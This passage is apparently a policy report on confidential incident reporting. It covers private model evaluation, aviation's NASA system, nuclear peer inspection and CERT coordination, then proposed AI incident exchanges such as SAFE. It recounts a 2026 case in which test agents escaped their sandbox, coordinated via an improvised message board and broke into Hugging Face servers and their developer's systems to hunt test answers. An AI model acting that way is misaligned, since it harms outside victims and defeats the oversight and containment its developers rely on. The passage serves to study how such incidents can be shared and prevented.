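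*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) projects that, for a model ten times larger, private methods would be 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than normal use. The parties would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes for each token, which would take 14 to 46 seconds even over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second. Homomorphic encryption, which lets one party compute on data without decrypting them, is also far too slow at this scale. For now, multiparty computation is much better suited to counting incidents than to testing models.

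### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A developer could publish a commitment, which is a fingerprint that fixes its model's weights without disclosing them, and later prove that a particular answer came from those weights. The evaluator would not have to trust a chip manufacturer, but the developer would see the evaluator's questions because it runs the model itself.

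Proofs of inference have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. A thousand such proofs would take about 26 hours and cost $64. Proving the sequence still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it.

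Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and Solberg reports that it has handled a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active for any one token. Each proof normally covers only one token, given up to 1,024 tokens of preceding text. An optional mode checks a whole reply by a looser standard.

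Both systems prove the output of a modified model that calculates with whole numbers, because the usual arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. In one test, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original model 86.3% of the time. A developer would have to serve customers the whole-number version for the proofs to apply to its product.

### What cryptography leaves open

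An enclave or a proof can show that a test used a particular set of weights, but not that customers get the same ones. A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and release a less cautious one. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the code and weights in the test enclave match those in deployment, which requires trustworthy evidence from the deployed system too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove a developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training.

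An intermediary could do a simpler check today by putting some of the test questions to the public product and comparing the answers. This is weak evidence because products add filters and extra instructions to the model. The check also exposes those questions to the developer.

The developer can't check the evaluator's input either. If its model scores badly on questions the developer has never seen, the developer can't tell whether the model is weak or the questions are flawed. The two sides could let an arbitrator read a sample of the questions after a dispute.

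They also have to decide how much the result may reveal. A score from 0 to 100 contains less than 7 bits of information, so one test can't leak much about the weights even if the program is badly written. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 characters each come to about 10 megabytes, and a competitor could use them to train a model that imitates the original. Records of the model's internal activity could reveal even more about its design.

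Finally, someone has to approve the code. In OpenMined's projects up to the 2024 trial, the model's owner could veto any test. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research. Reviewing code also takes skill, because a harmless-looking line might copy part of the weights into the result. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, ahead of computing costs. An intermediary could employ reviewers whom both sides trust. They would read the programs but never the weights or the questions, so they would have much less to reveal if they later joined a competitor.

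These methods do much less for incident reports, which engineers have to read if they are to prevent the same failure.

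## Confidential reporting in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

Engineers have to read incident reports, so someone has to collect detailed accounts of embarrassing mistakes without making people regret reporting them. American aviation has done this since 1976. Nuclear operators and software companies use different methods.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

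The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a reporting programme in May 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the agency recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, so it asked NASA to act as a third party. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. The FAA pays for it and offers reporters some protection from penalties.

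NASA can't punish pilots and doesn't compete with airlines, but it is part of the government. Its example qualifies Ball's argument that firms would find a government agency harder to trust than a private body. Pilots seem to have cared more about keeping their reports away from the agency that could punish them than about whether a government body received them.

### What happens to a report

Suppose an airline pilot misreads a taxi instruction and crosses a runway where she should have stopped. Nobody is hurt. That evening she reports it on NASA's online form, entering her name and address in the top section, called the identification strip. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next.

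1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. If the hazard looks serious, they send an alert, without her identity, to an organisation that can fix it.
2. They combine her report with any others about the same event, such as one from the controller.
3. An analyst may telephone her to clear up a detail, and adds her answer to the record.
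4. They remove everything that could identify her and return the strip to her as proof that she filed.
5. After a final check, the record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

If analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System have questions about a pilot's report, they must call her before they return the strip of the form that identifies her. Afterwards, NASA can't ask her anything else, but it also can't give her name to a court or lose it to a hacker.

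NASA records a broad category for every report but selects only some for full analysis. An older InvestigateWest article put the fully processed share at 20%, when about ten part-time experts read the reports. The reporting system's director said then that its funding had been flat since 1997.

### Removing the clues

De-identification means removing the details that would show who filed a report. Removing names alone is rarely enough, so analysts at NASA take out revealing flight details as well as the names of the pilot and the airline.

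Suppose an airport handles 20,000 flights a month, and 400 of them (2%) use the type of aircraft named in a pilot's confidential report. If the report also says the plane landed after midnight, as 5% of flights do, 20 flights match. If it gives the date too, probably only one matches, and anyone with access to the airline's rosters can look up the crew. Leaving out the date hides the pilot among 20 flights, and leaving out the hour as well hides her among 400. But if tiredness caused the mistake, other pilots need to know the hour. The analyst has to judge which details the lesson depends on, and an experienced pilot can do that better than a clerk who removes words on a list.

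Reports from AI developers would be harder to anonymize because there would be far fewer possible sources. If only five companies could have filed a report, readers would know the source was one of the five even after every identifying detail had been removed, and a mention of one unusual product feature could reveal which.

### What a pilot gets for reporting

The FAA regards a report to NASA as a sign of a constructive attitude. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, perhaps because the controller reported her separately, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. She must have broken the rule inadvertently. The violation must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that she lacks the competence to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. She must also prove that she filed within ten days of the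 violation, or of when she should have known about it, which is why she keeps the strip.

The FAA also promises not to use the report itself to discipline the person who filed it. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes such as drug trafficking. If someone reports one of these to the ASRS, NASA forwards the report to the responsible agency with the reporter's name attached.

The waiver largely solves the free-rider problem for individual pilots, because a pilot who files a report gets protection against losing her licence with little effort. The exclusions keep the waiver from protecting pilots who fly recklessly.

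Companies have different worries, especially that a report will become public. In October 2026 the FAA finalised an order for the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership in which government and industry share safety data. Ryan's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (2026) explains that the order generally exempts information participants submit voluntarily from public-records requests. It doesn't protect information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA may still publish de-identified findings. American aviation had half a century of experience with voluntary reporting by then, but the FAA still thought companies might withhold information without this protection.

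### What the reports have changed

The ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots filed just over half of the 8,846 reports, and NASA issued 36 alerts. These figures don't measure how dangerous flying is. For example, reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

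One alert in 2023 concerned two charts that showed aircraft circling in different directions while waiting near a navigation beacon. Pilots used one chart and controllers used the other. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy, said it was telling the Chicago control centre, and expected to correct the charts by 5 October. NASA says its reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight.

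NASA can't order anyone to fix anything, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Information can also accumulate without leading to action. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in roughly the previous three years. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* concludes that the FAA and the Army had not adequately identified and addressed long-standing weaknesses in how they managed such risks.

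### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The backlash hit every American nuclear operator, including those that had done nothing wrong, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

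INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how INPO inspects nuclear plants. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant. Some are INPO staff and others come from competing or neighbouring power companies. These companies lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies, examines maintenance and judges whether managers put safety first. INPO then privately gives the company's chief executive a rating from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose safety margin is substantially reduced.

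INPO members may not share its evaluation reports with outsiders, and they agree to use the information it gives them to improve operations, not to gain a commercial advantage. They also avoid using INPO's documents in lawsuits. INPO shares lessons from equipment failures and accidents with all members, but it withholds the details of individual evaluations and the companies' cost and sales data.

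Executives of member utilities fill the board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so the inspected companies control the inspector. In other industries, this would probably make the inspector too lenient. It may work here partly because each chief executive wants INPO to be strict with all the others. If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though by 2007 it had never needed to.

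Suspension from INPO would threaten an operator's insurance. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which sells policies only to INPO members. NEIL's staff can read the evaluation reports at INPO's office, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that INPO's inspections affect the premiums. A bad rating therefore costs the operator money even though the public never sees it.

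The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke a plant's licence, is the backstop for INPO's system. INPO doesn't routinely give the NRC individual evaluations, but it encourages plants to let NRC inspectors read them on site. If INPO discovers a defect that the law requires an operator to report, it tells the operator first. If the operator doesn't report the defect, INPO must make sure the NRC is told. According to the same insurance paper, which draws on Joseph Rees's history of INPO, the institute once got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

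INPO's confidentiality therefore has a limit, which members know in advance. People living near a plant have a better reason than members to object to the confidentiality, because they can't find out the plant's rating. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* raises a similar concern about SAFE, an incident-sharing scheme proposed for AI in August 2026, and warns against treating reputational damage as a public-safety reason to keep information secret.

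### How much credit INPO deserves

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power, and its safety systems shut the reactor down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns that year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to a seventh of their 1980s levels. These figures come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) itself, but the improvement is too large to be explained by how INPO presented the data.

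INPO's contribution to the improvement is much harder to establish. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits later progress to INPO, the utilities' own safety culture, and a strong regulator and its focus on the largest risks. Competition in electricity markets also rewarded companies whose plants ran without interruption. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

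A narrower programme offers a slightly better test. Failures of plants' main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003, and INPO began special review visits in 2004. Three years later, INPO said only that the trend had stabilised and might be starting to improve. This was an honest account of a modest result, although three years is a short time in an industry that replaces large equipment slowly.

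INPO's peer inspections did not prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, after more than two decades of these inspections, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO could still make the whole industry act on the failure. It wrote up what had gone wrong, including the plant's poor safety culture, and says every American nuclear station carried out its recommendations.

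### Who may pass a warning on

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) lets firms in one sector share information about security threats. American banks set up theirs in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged industries to create them. A bank that spots a new kind of attack sends the details to the ISAC, which can remove the bank's name before warning the other members.

The sender usually attaches a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings that security teams use worldwide:

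| Label | Who may receive the information |
| --- | --- |
| Red | Only the individuals in the meeting or conversation |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need to know to protect themselves |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

If a bank marks a warning Amber+Strict, a competitor's security team may show it to the engineers who run the affected servers, but not to an outside supplier. If the supplier has to make the repair, the team asks the bank for permission to share the warning.

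The labels are simple enough to use in an emergency, when nobody has time to negotiate an NDA. But they govern only who sees the information. They don't stop a recipient from using a warning to win customers, and they aren't contracts in themselves, so ISACs also need membership agreements and a way to expel members who break them.

### One flaw in many competitors' products

When a flaw affects technology that several companies share, the first company to publish a repair reveals the flaw to anyone who wants to attack the others. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases since 1988. When a researcher reports a flaw, the centre works out which vendors it affects and contacts them privately. All parties agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until a set date, and can discuss repairs in a shared online case file. The centre then publishes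 the flaw and what each vendor has done about it.

By default, the CERT Coordination Center publishes a software flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the vendors, whether or not they have fixed it. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. The deadline keeps the slowest vendor from holding up everyone else, and it means that a vendor that does nothing will have to explain itself to its customers.

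In 2017 the Belgian researcher Mathy Vanhoef found a flaw in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. It affected almost every maker of phones, laptops and routers. He told a few vendors in July, then brought in CERT/CC, which alerted vendors more widely on 28 August. The public learned of the flaw on 16 October. The embargo held with one exception. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, did not want to withhold a finished fix, so Vanhoef let them release it early without explaining what it fixed. He later called this a mistake, because an attacker could have studied the change and worked out the flaw. He said that in future he would notify OpenBSD closer to the end of an embargo.

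A vendor that wants early warnings in future has a reason to respect the embargo. This incentive works without fines, courts or bonds, provided someone can tell who broke the embargo. OpenBSD's repair was public, whereas AI developers can quietly change a filter on their own servers. A quiet change is less likely to tip off attackers but harder for an intermediary to check.

### Many readers and few contributors

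Threat-sharing schemes often have far more recipients than contributors. The US Department of Homeland Security runs an automated exchange for signs of cyberattacks under the 2015 Cybersecurity Act. In 2018, Nextgov reported that about 190 organisations outside the federal government received data from the exchange, but only six sent any. The department's inspector general later found that the number of indicators shared through the exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Because the exchange is run by the government rather than by an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), these figures may overstate companies' reluctance to share with one another. ISACs rarely publish comparable figures.

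Volunteers can also produce less new information than their numbers suggest. Bouwman and colleagues (2022) studied a coalition of more than 4,000 people who shared warnings about pandemic-related cyberattacks, and found that it mostly collected information industry sources already had. The web addresses on its list that did concern the pandemic were more valuable, because existing detection systems had identified only about a quarter of them by the time the coalition listed them.

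The ASRS and INPO get more from their participants, and both give them incentives beyond goodwill. A pilot who files a report may have a penalty waived. INPO expects members to report operating experience promptly, and a company that refuses to cooperate puts its insurance at risk. An AI body that let members read everything without contributing would probably receive few reports, like the Homeland Security exchange.

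### Whether AI has the right conditions

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using incident statistics, regulatory documents and case histories. They conclude that voluntary schemes can play an important part in governing frontier AI, and they make five recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to national regulators. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds similar optimism in other work that borrows safety rules from these industries.

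Simpson and colleagues chose industries where such groups had been key to improving safety, so their cases can show how a successful scheme works but not how often similar schemes fail. Some conditions seem to have helped in these cases. Participants got something in return, they suffered from one another's accidents, and a regulator could step in. Critics can reasonably object that AI developers lack several of these conditions.

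American nuclear operators must help pay for a major accident at any operator's plant, but AI developers have no such obligation to one another. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible firm can't afford, giving them a reason to monitor one another. But nuclear history suggests that shared liability isn't enough. Congress introduced it for nuclear operators in 1975, with payments due only after an accident, and the operators created no effective system of self-policing until Three Mile Island four years later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes the change to the accident and to paying premiums in advance.

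A shared reputation may matter more, but it protects AI developers less than it protected power companies, because AI customers can switch. Suppose five developers each have $10 billion in annual revenue. After an accident at one of them, customers spend 10% less on AI, and half of that firm's remaining business moves to the other four. Each of the four then has about $10.1 billion in revenue. If spending falls by 20% instead, each has $9 billion. In this example, rivals lose revenue only when the accident shrinks the market by more than about 11%. Developers therefore have a strong common interest in preventing an accident that damages the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did, and a much weaker one in preventing a competitor's ordinary failures.

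The lack of common technology seems a smaller obstacle. American reactors already differ in design, but they have similar pumps and turbines, and their operators make similar mistakes. AI developers also use similar methods, and the same adversarial prompt often works against several models. But much of what these developers have in common is also a trade secret. INPO now faces this problem with start-ups that are designing new kinds of reactor. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that the start-ups understandably want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO is drawing up NDAs just to be able to talk to some of them. AI developers may learn more from INPO's experience with these start-ups than from its record with established utilities.

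The most serious objection is that confidential reporting needs a strong regulator. CERT/CC manages without one because it can publish a flaw without the vendor's consent and because outsiders find many flaws themselves. But outsiders may never learn of near misses inside a company. The FAA can persuade pilots to report such mistakes by waiving penalties it could otherwise impose. No federal agency licenses frontier AI models, so there are far fewer penalties to waive.

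LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient, and wants mandatory incident reporting with powers to investigate. A confidential scheme could operate alongside this, as it does in American aviation, where airlines must report accidents to federal investigators and NASA's system collects near misses that don't legally have to be reported.

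## Sharing incident reports among AI developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. For a week after the break-in ended, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Both have since published accounts that include dates, so we can estimate what a shared reporting channel would have changed.

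### Two companies, one break-in

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were looking for the test answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They got in with the help of login credentials that users had left exposed online, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

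| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders trace an alert to the cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken over the server that supplies its agents with software, and shuts it down |
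| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
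| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but did not know which model powered it. The company had already reported the break-in to law enforcement. According to Reuters, as relayed by CTech, Hugging Face and OpenAI did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, because OpenAI was asking as a possible victim on 17 July.

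The match came from stolen credentials. OpenAI found some in files its agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had also come across the storage account and the address of an OpenAI server.

### What a shared channel could have sped up

If Hugging Face had sent the server address and the account name to a trusted hub on 16 July, and every member had been required to search its records within a day, OpenAI could have found the match on 17 July, three days sooner than it did. Those days mattered because on 19 July OpenAI's agents broke further into its own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets there. The three-day estimate assumes that Hugging Face had found both clues by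 16 July, which its public account doesn't establish.

A hub might also have helped Hugging Face investigate. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. If a hub vouched for a known victim, developers could exempt the victim's investigators from such safeguards within hours.

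To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would have had to recognise the earlier warnings. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the compromised software, about the flaw it had found. This ordinary vulnerability disclosure did not warn other AI developers that test agents were cooperating to escape. But OpenAI's own incident-response leaders had not grasped the importance of the message board, and a company can't report a pattern to its competitors if the employees who noticed it haven't made their managers aware of it.

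Other developers probably needed the warning. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### What the SAFE draft would require

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition formed the previous month, published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters.

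Members would report an AI system that accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." Members would therefore report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. This closes a loophole, since many of these incidents begin in tests.

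The draft sets a series of deadlines. If they had applied to OpenAI from 20 July, when it made the connection, they would have worked out like this:

| Requirement | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify the affected organisation | As soon as possible | Told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days, or 24 July | Made a public statement on 21 July |
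| Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate | 30 days, or 19 August | Made a public statement on 21 July |
| Report on repairs | 90 days, or 18 October | Published a technical report with planned repairs by 26 August |

The draft would also require companies to notify customers of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it moved about as fast as the draft would have required. The harmful delay came earlier, when it had alerts but no explanation for them. A deadline that starts when a company identifies an incident does little to shorten that delay.

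The near-miss rule might have done more. If OpenAI had treated its discovery on Sunday 5 July as reportable, a confidential report would have been due on Thursday 9 July, two days before the break-in began. That would have left a hub very little time to read the report and warn others. But a senior person at OpenAI might have had to approve the report, and might have asked why the tests had already resumed.

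SAFE's reviewers would examine the model as well as its safeguards, tools, runtime environment, monitoring, suppliers and human operators. That scope suits the Hugging Face case, in which a software flaw, a shared password and a decision to let a test continue all contributed. SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies and publish recommendations, perhaps with tests that other companies can run.

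This would require members to preserve prompts, records of each agent's actions and permissions, and any human approvals. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* lists nine categories of evidence and warns that an event that leaves none of them may never count as an incident. One example might be an agent misleading its operator without touching another system. SAFE is mainly a security scheme, so it would miss some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers.

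The draft calls for independent governance, with no single company or part of the industry controlling the findings. It would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". The CircleID commentator, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects that no public body would receive the reports, as NASA does in aviation. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help define incident categories and share the lessons, without seeing confidential reports or having a veto.

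One proposed rule for publication would let the company involved correct errors and point out specific dangers, but not decide by itself that publishing was unsafe. Any exception would be documented, open to review and limited in time. The right to correct errors would ease a company's fear that a mistaken report could damage it permanently, and the lack of a veto would prevent it from burying an accurate one.

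### An alliance without the largest developers

OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it proposed SAFE. Cawley (2026) noted in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that Google was also missing when Nvidia launched the alliance in July. The alliance soon grew to more than 120 organisations, and SecurityWeek lists Amazon among the new members. But people can't learn much from a scheme for reporting what frontier models do in testing unless the companies that test those models take part.

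Nvidia's role may have been one obstacle, because it sells chips to most of the leading developers and publishes its own models, so it has commercial reasons to care about those developers' failures. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports that the alliance moved at the start of September to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. He expects the change to make companies more willing to contribute.

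The new host, the Linux Foundation, will probably be acceptable to the missing developers. Anthropic and OpenAI helped set up another Linux Foundation body in December 2025 to look after software that connects AI agents to other tools. But sharing public code requires much less trust than sharing incident reports, and the Open Secure AI Alliance also promotes a cause. Its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, calls open models and weights "foundational to secure AI". OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mostly from closed models, so they could reasonably hesitate to join a campaign against that approach in order to report an accident. SAFE could avoid the problem by letting companies take part without joining the alliance.

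OpenAI has joined more than 130 companies in a separate call for a coordinated response to AI security threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. Both coalitions have long lists of supporters, but supporting cooperation is easier than handing over a report. As of early December 2026, SAFE still appears to be a draft. The alliance's website presents it as the current request for comments, and there is no public sign that it has begun taking reports.

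### Guessing who filed a report

A pilot who reports an incident to NASA is hard to identify among thousands of others, but an AI exchange may have only a few members. Suppose it has six, all equally likely to have an incident. An outsider who reads an anonymous report has a one-in-six chance of guessing the source. If the report mentions a product feature that only two members offer, the chance rises to one in two.

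Other members can identify the source of a report more easily than an outsider can, because each knows which reports it filed. A member can rule itself out, which leaves five suspects. If it is one of the two companies with the unusual feature, it knows the report came from the other. The competitor with the most similar product is therefore the reader most likely to identify the source, and it could also gain the most from the information.

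Some members will be more likely to have incidents than others. If one company runs half of all the agent tests in the industry, readers of an anonymous report will assume there is about a 50% chance it came from that company, before they read any details. Its staff may then hesitate to report anything, because readers will blame them for other companies' failures as well as their own.

Admitting 120 organisations does little to hide which frontier developer filed a report. A random guess at the source would be right less than one time in a hundred, but only a handful of members could have reported an unreleased model that broke out of a capability test. The extra members do much more to protect the anonymity of a bank reporting a misbehaving customer-service agent.

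Anonymity matters most for near misses. When an agent has broken into another company, the victim has to learn whose agent it was, and SAFE expects the responsible company to publish the basic facts. A near miss has no victim, so the company can keep it secret indefinitely if it doesn't trust the exchange.

### Delay, aggregation and tiered access

An exchange can delay a report until its details are less likely to reveal which company is involved. If two companies offer a feature in July and five offer it by January, an outsider's chance of guessing the right one falls from one in two to one in five. But the agents were inside Hugging Face for only three days. A warning six months later would come too late to stop such an attack, though it could still help developers design the next sandbox.

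Aggregation hides the source by combining reports. The exchange might announce that several developers' agents had misused software servers, but only after at least three members had reported such misuse. Suppose each of six members has a 20% chance of reporting a particular type of failure in a quarter. At least one will report it in about 74% of quarters, but three or more will in only about 10%. The rule would block a warning in most quarters when someone had reported the failure. It would also hold back any failure that only one company had seen so far, which may be the most valuable kind of report. With 60 members and the same reporting rate, the exchange would almost always receive at least three reports.

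Under tiered access, a few named engineers at each company read the full report immediately, while everyone else gets a summary. If six members each name five engineers, 30 people see the details. If each reader has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 14%. With 300 readers, it would be 78%. The drawback is that other engineers who may need the details don't get them, including those at small developers outside the inner group. Tiered access also doesn't prevent the 30 readers, who know the industry best, from guessing the source.

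Tiered access seems the best starting point because it is the only one of these methods that gets a usable warning out quickly. The exchange could add the others later by releasing a fuller account after some months and publishing totals once a year.

Sometimes the detail that identifies the source is also the useful one. In the Hugging Face case, the address of OpenAI's server would have revealed the source to anyone who read it, but it could also have solved the case. A hub shouldn't send that address to every member. It could look up the owner and ask OpenAI privately, or let members compare lists using private set intersection. Neither method needs a written account of the incident, which could follow later through the slower channels.

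### An AI-ISAC, a flaw centre or a government office

SAFE is one of several competing designs. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed an ISAC for AI (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI-related security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals. These operators need to know how attackers are using AI and which products are unsafe. A frontier developer also needs to know how a competitor's sandbox failed, and the competitor is unlikely to explain that in front of its customers. One organisation could serve both groups, but it would need a separate, smaller circle for developers.

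Having Homeland Security lead the centre would give the centre access to government intelligence. It might also discourage contributions, since few organisations have sent anything to the automated exchange the department already runs.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a coordination centre that would receive standard reports from users and outside researchers and pass them to every company affected, much as CERT/CC does for software. The centre would depend much less on companies being candid about their own failures, because the people filing reports usually don't work for the company at fault. However, those people can't see a developer's internal tests.

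Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous, usually voluntary and multidirectional, from government reporting, which formally notifies a government that a particular event has occurred. Government reporting can be compulsory. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to notify a state office within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the state office must also publish an anonymised annual summary, but the law covers so few companies that readers may be able to identify them.

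The California law defines critical incidents narrowly. Several of its categories require death or injury, and the category for models that deceive their developers excludes deception during evaluations. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified as a critical incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader in this respect and calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

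Neither sort of report automatically reaches competitors. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement by 16 July, but OpenAI found the connection through its own alert and a direct enquiry. One case proves little, but police collect evidence about a suspect and don't normally circulate technical clues to every company whose systems might be involved.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting to an independent outside organisation. That seems better than a single system, because a government could require reports of serious harm while a private exchange collected the near misses that no law covers. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, also argues for reporting after release, as happens with the side effects of medicines, because many risks depend on how people use a model and testing can't reveal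 them all.

### When both companies told the government first

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government before the public about findings that were too dangerous to circulate. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

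The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies have brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. The National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to speed up the same change. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the United States, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

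The government could do this better than a private exchange could have. It has cryptographers who can check the result, it can direct its own agencies to act, and it has established ways to brief allies. Sending the mathematics to 120 companies would have multiplied the chance of a leak without helping most of them, because they only need to know which systems to replace and how soon.

Governments can also exploit weaknesses in encryption. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Given the history of Crypto AG, a foreign company might worry about what they decide. By announcing that the weaknesses exist, the two companies made it harder for any agency to keep the matter secret.

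The case is weak evidence that developers will report their own failures to a government. Neither company had done anything wrong, and the discovery showed how capable their models were. A developer whose agents had broken into a hospital would risk a fine or a lawsuit by reporting it.

### Early publication and candour

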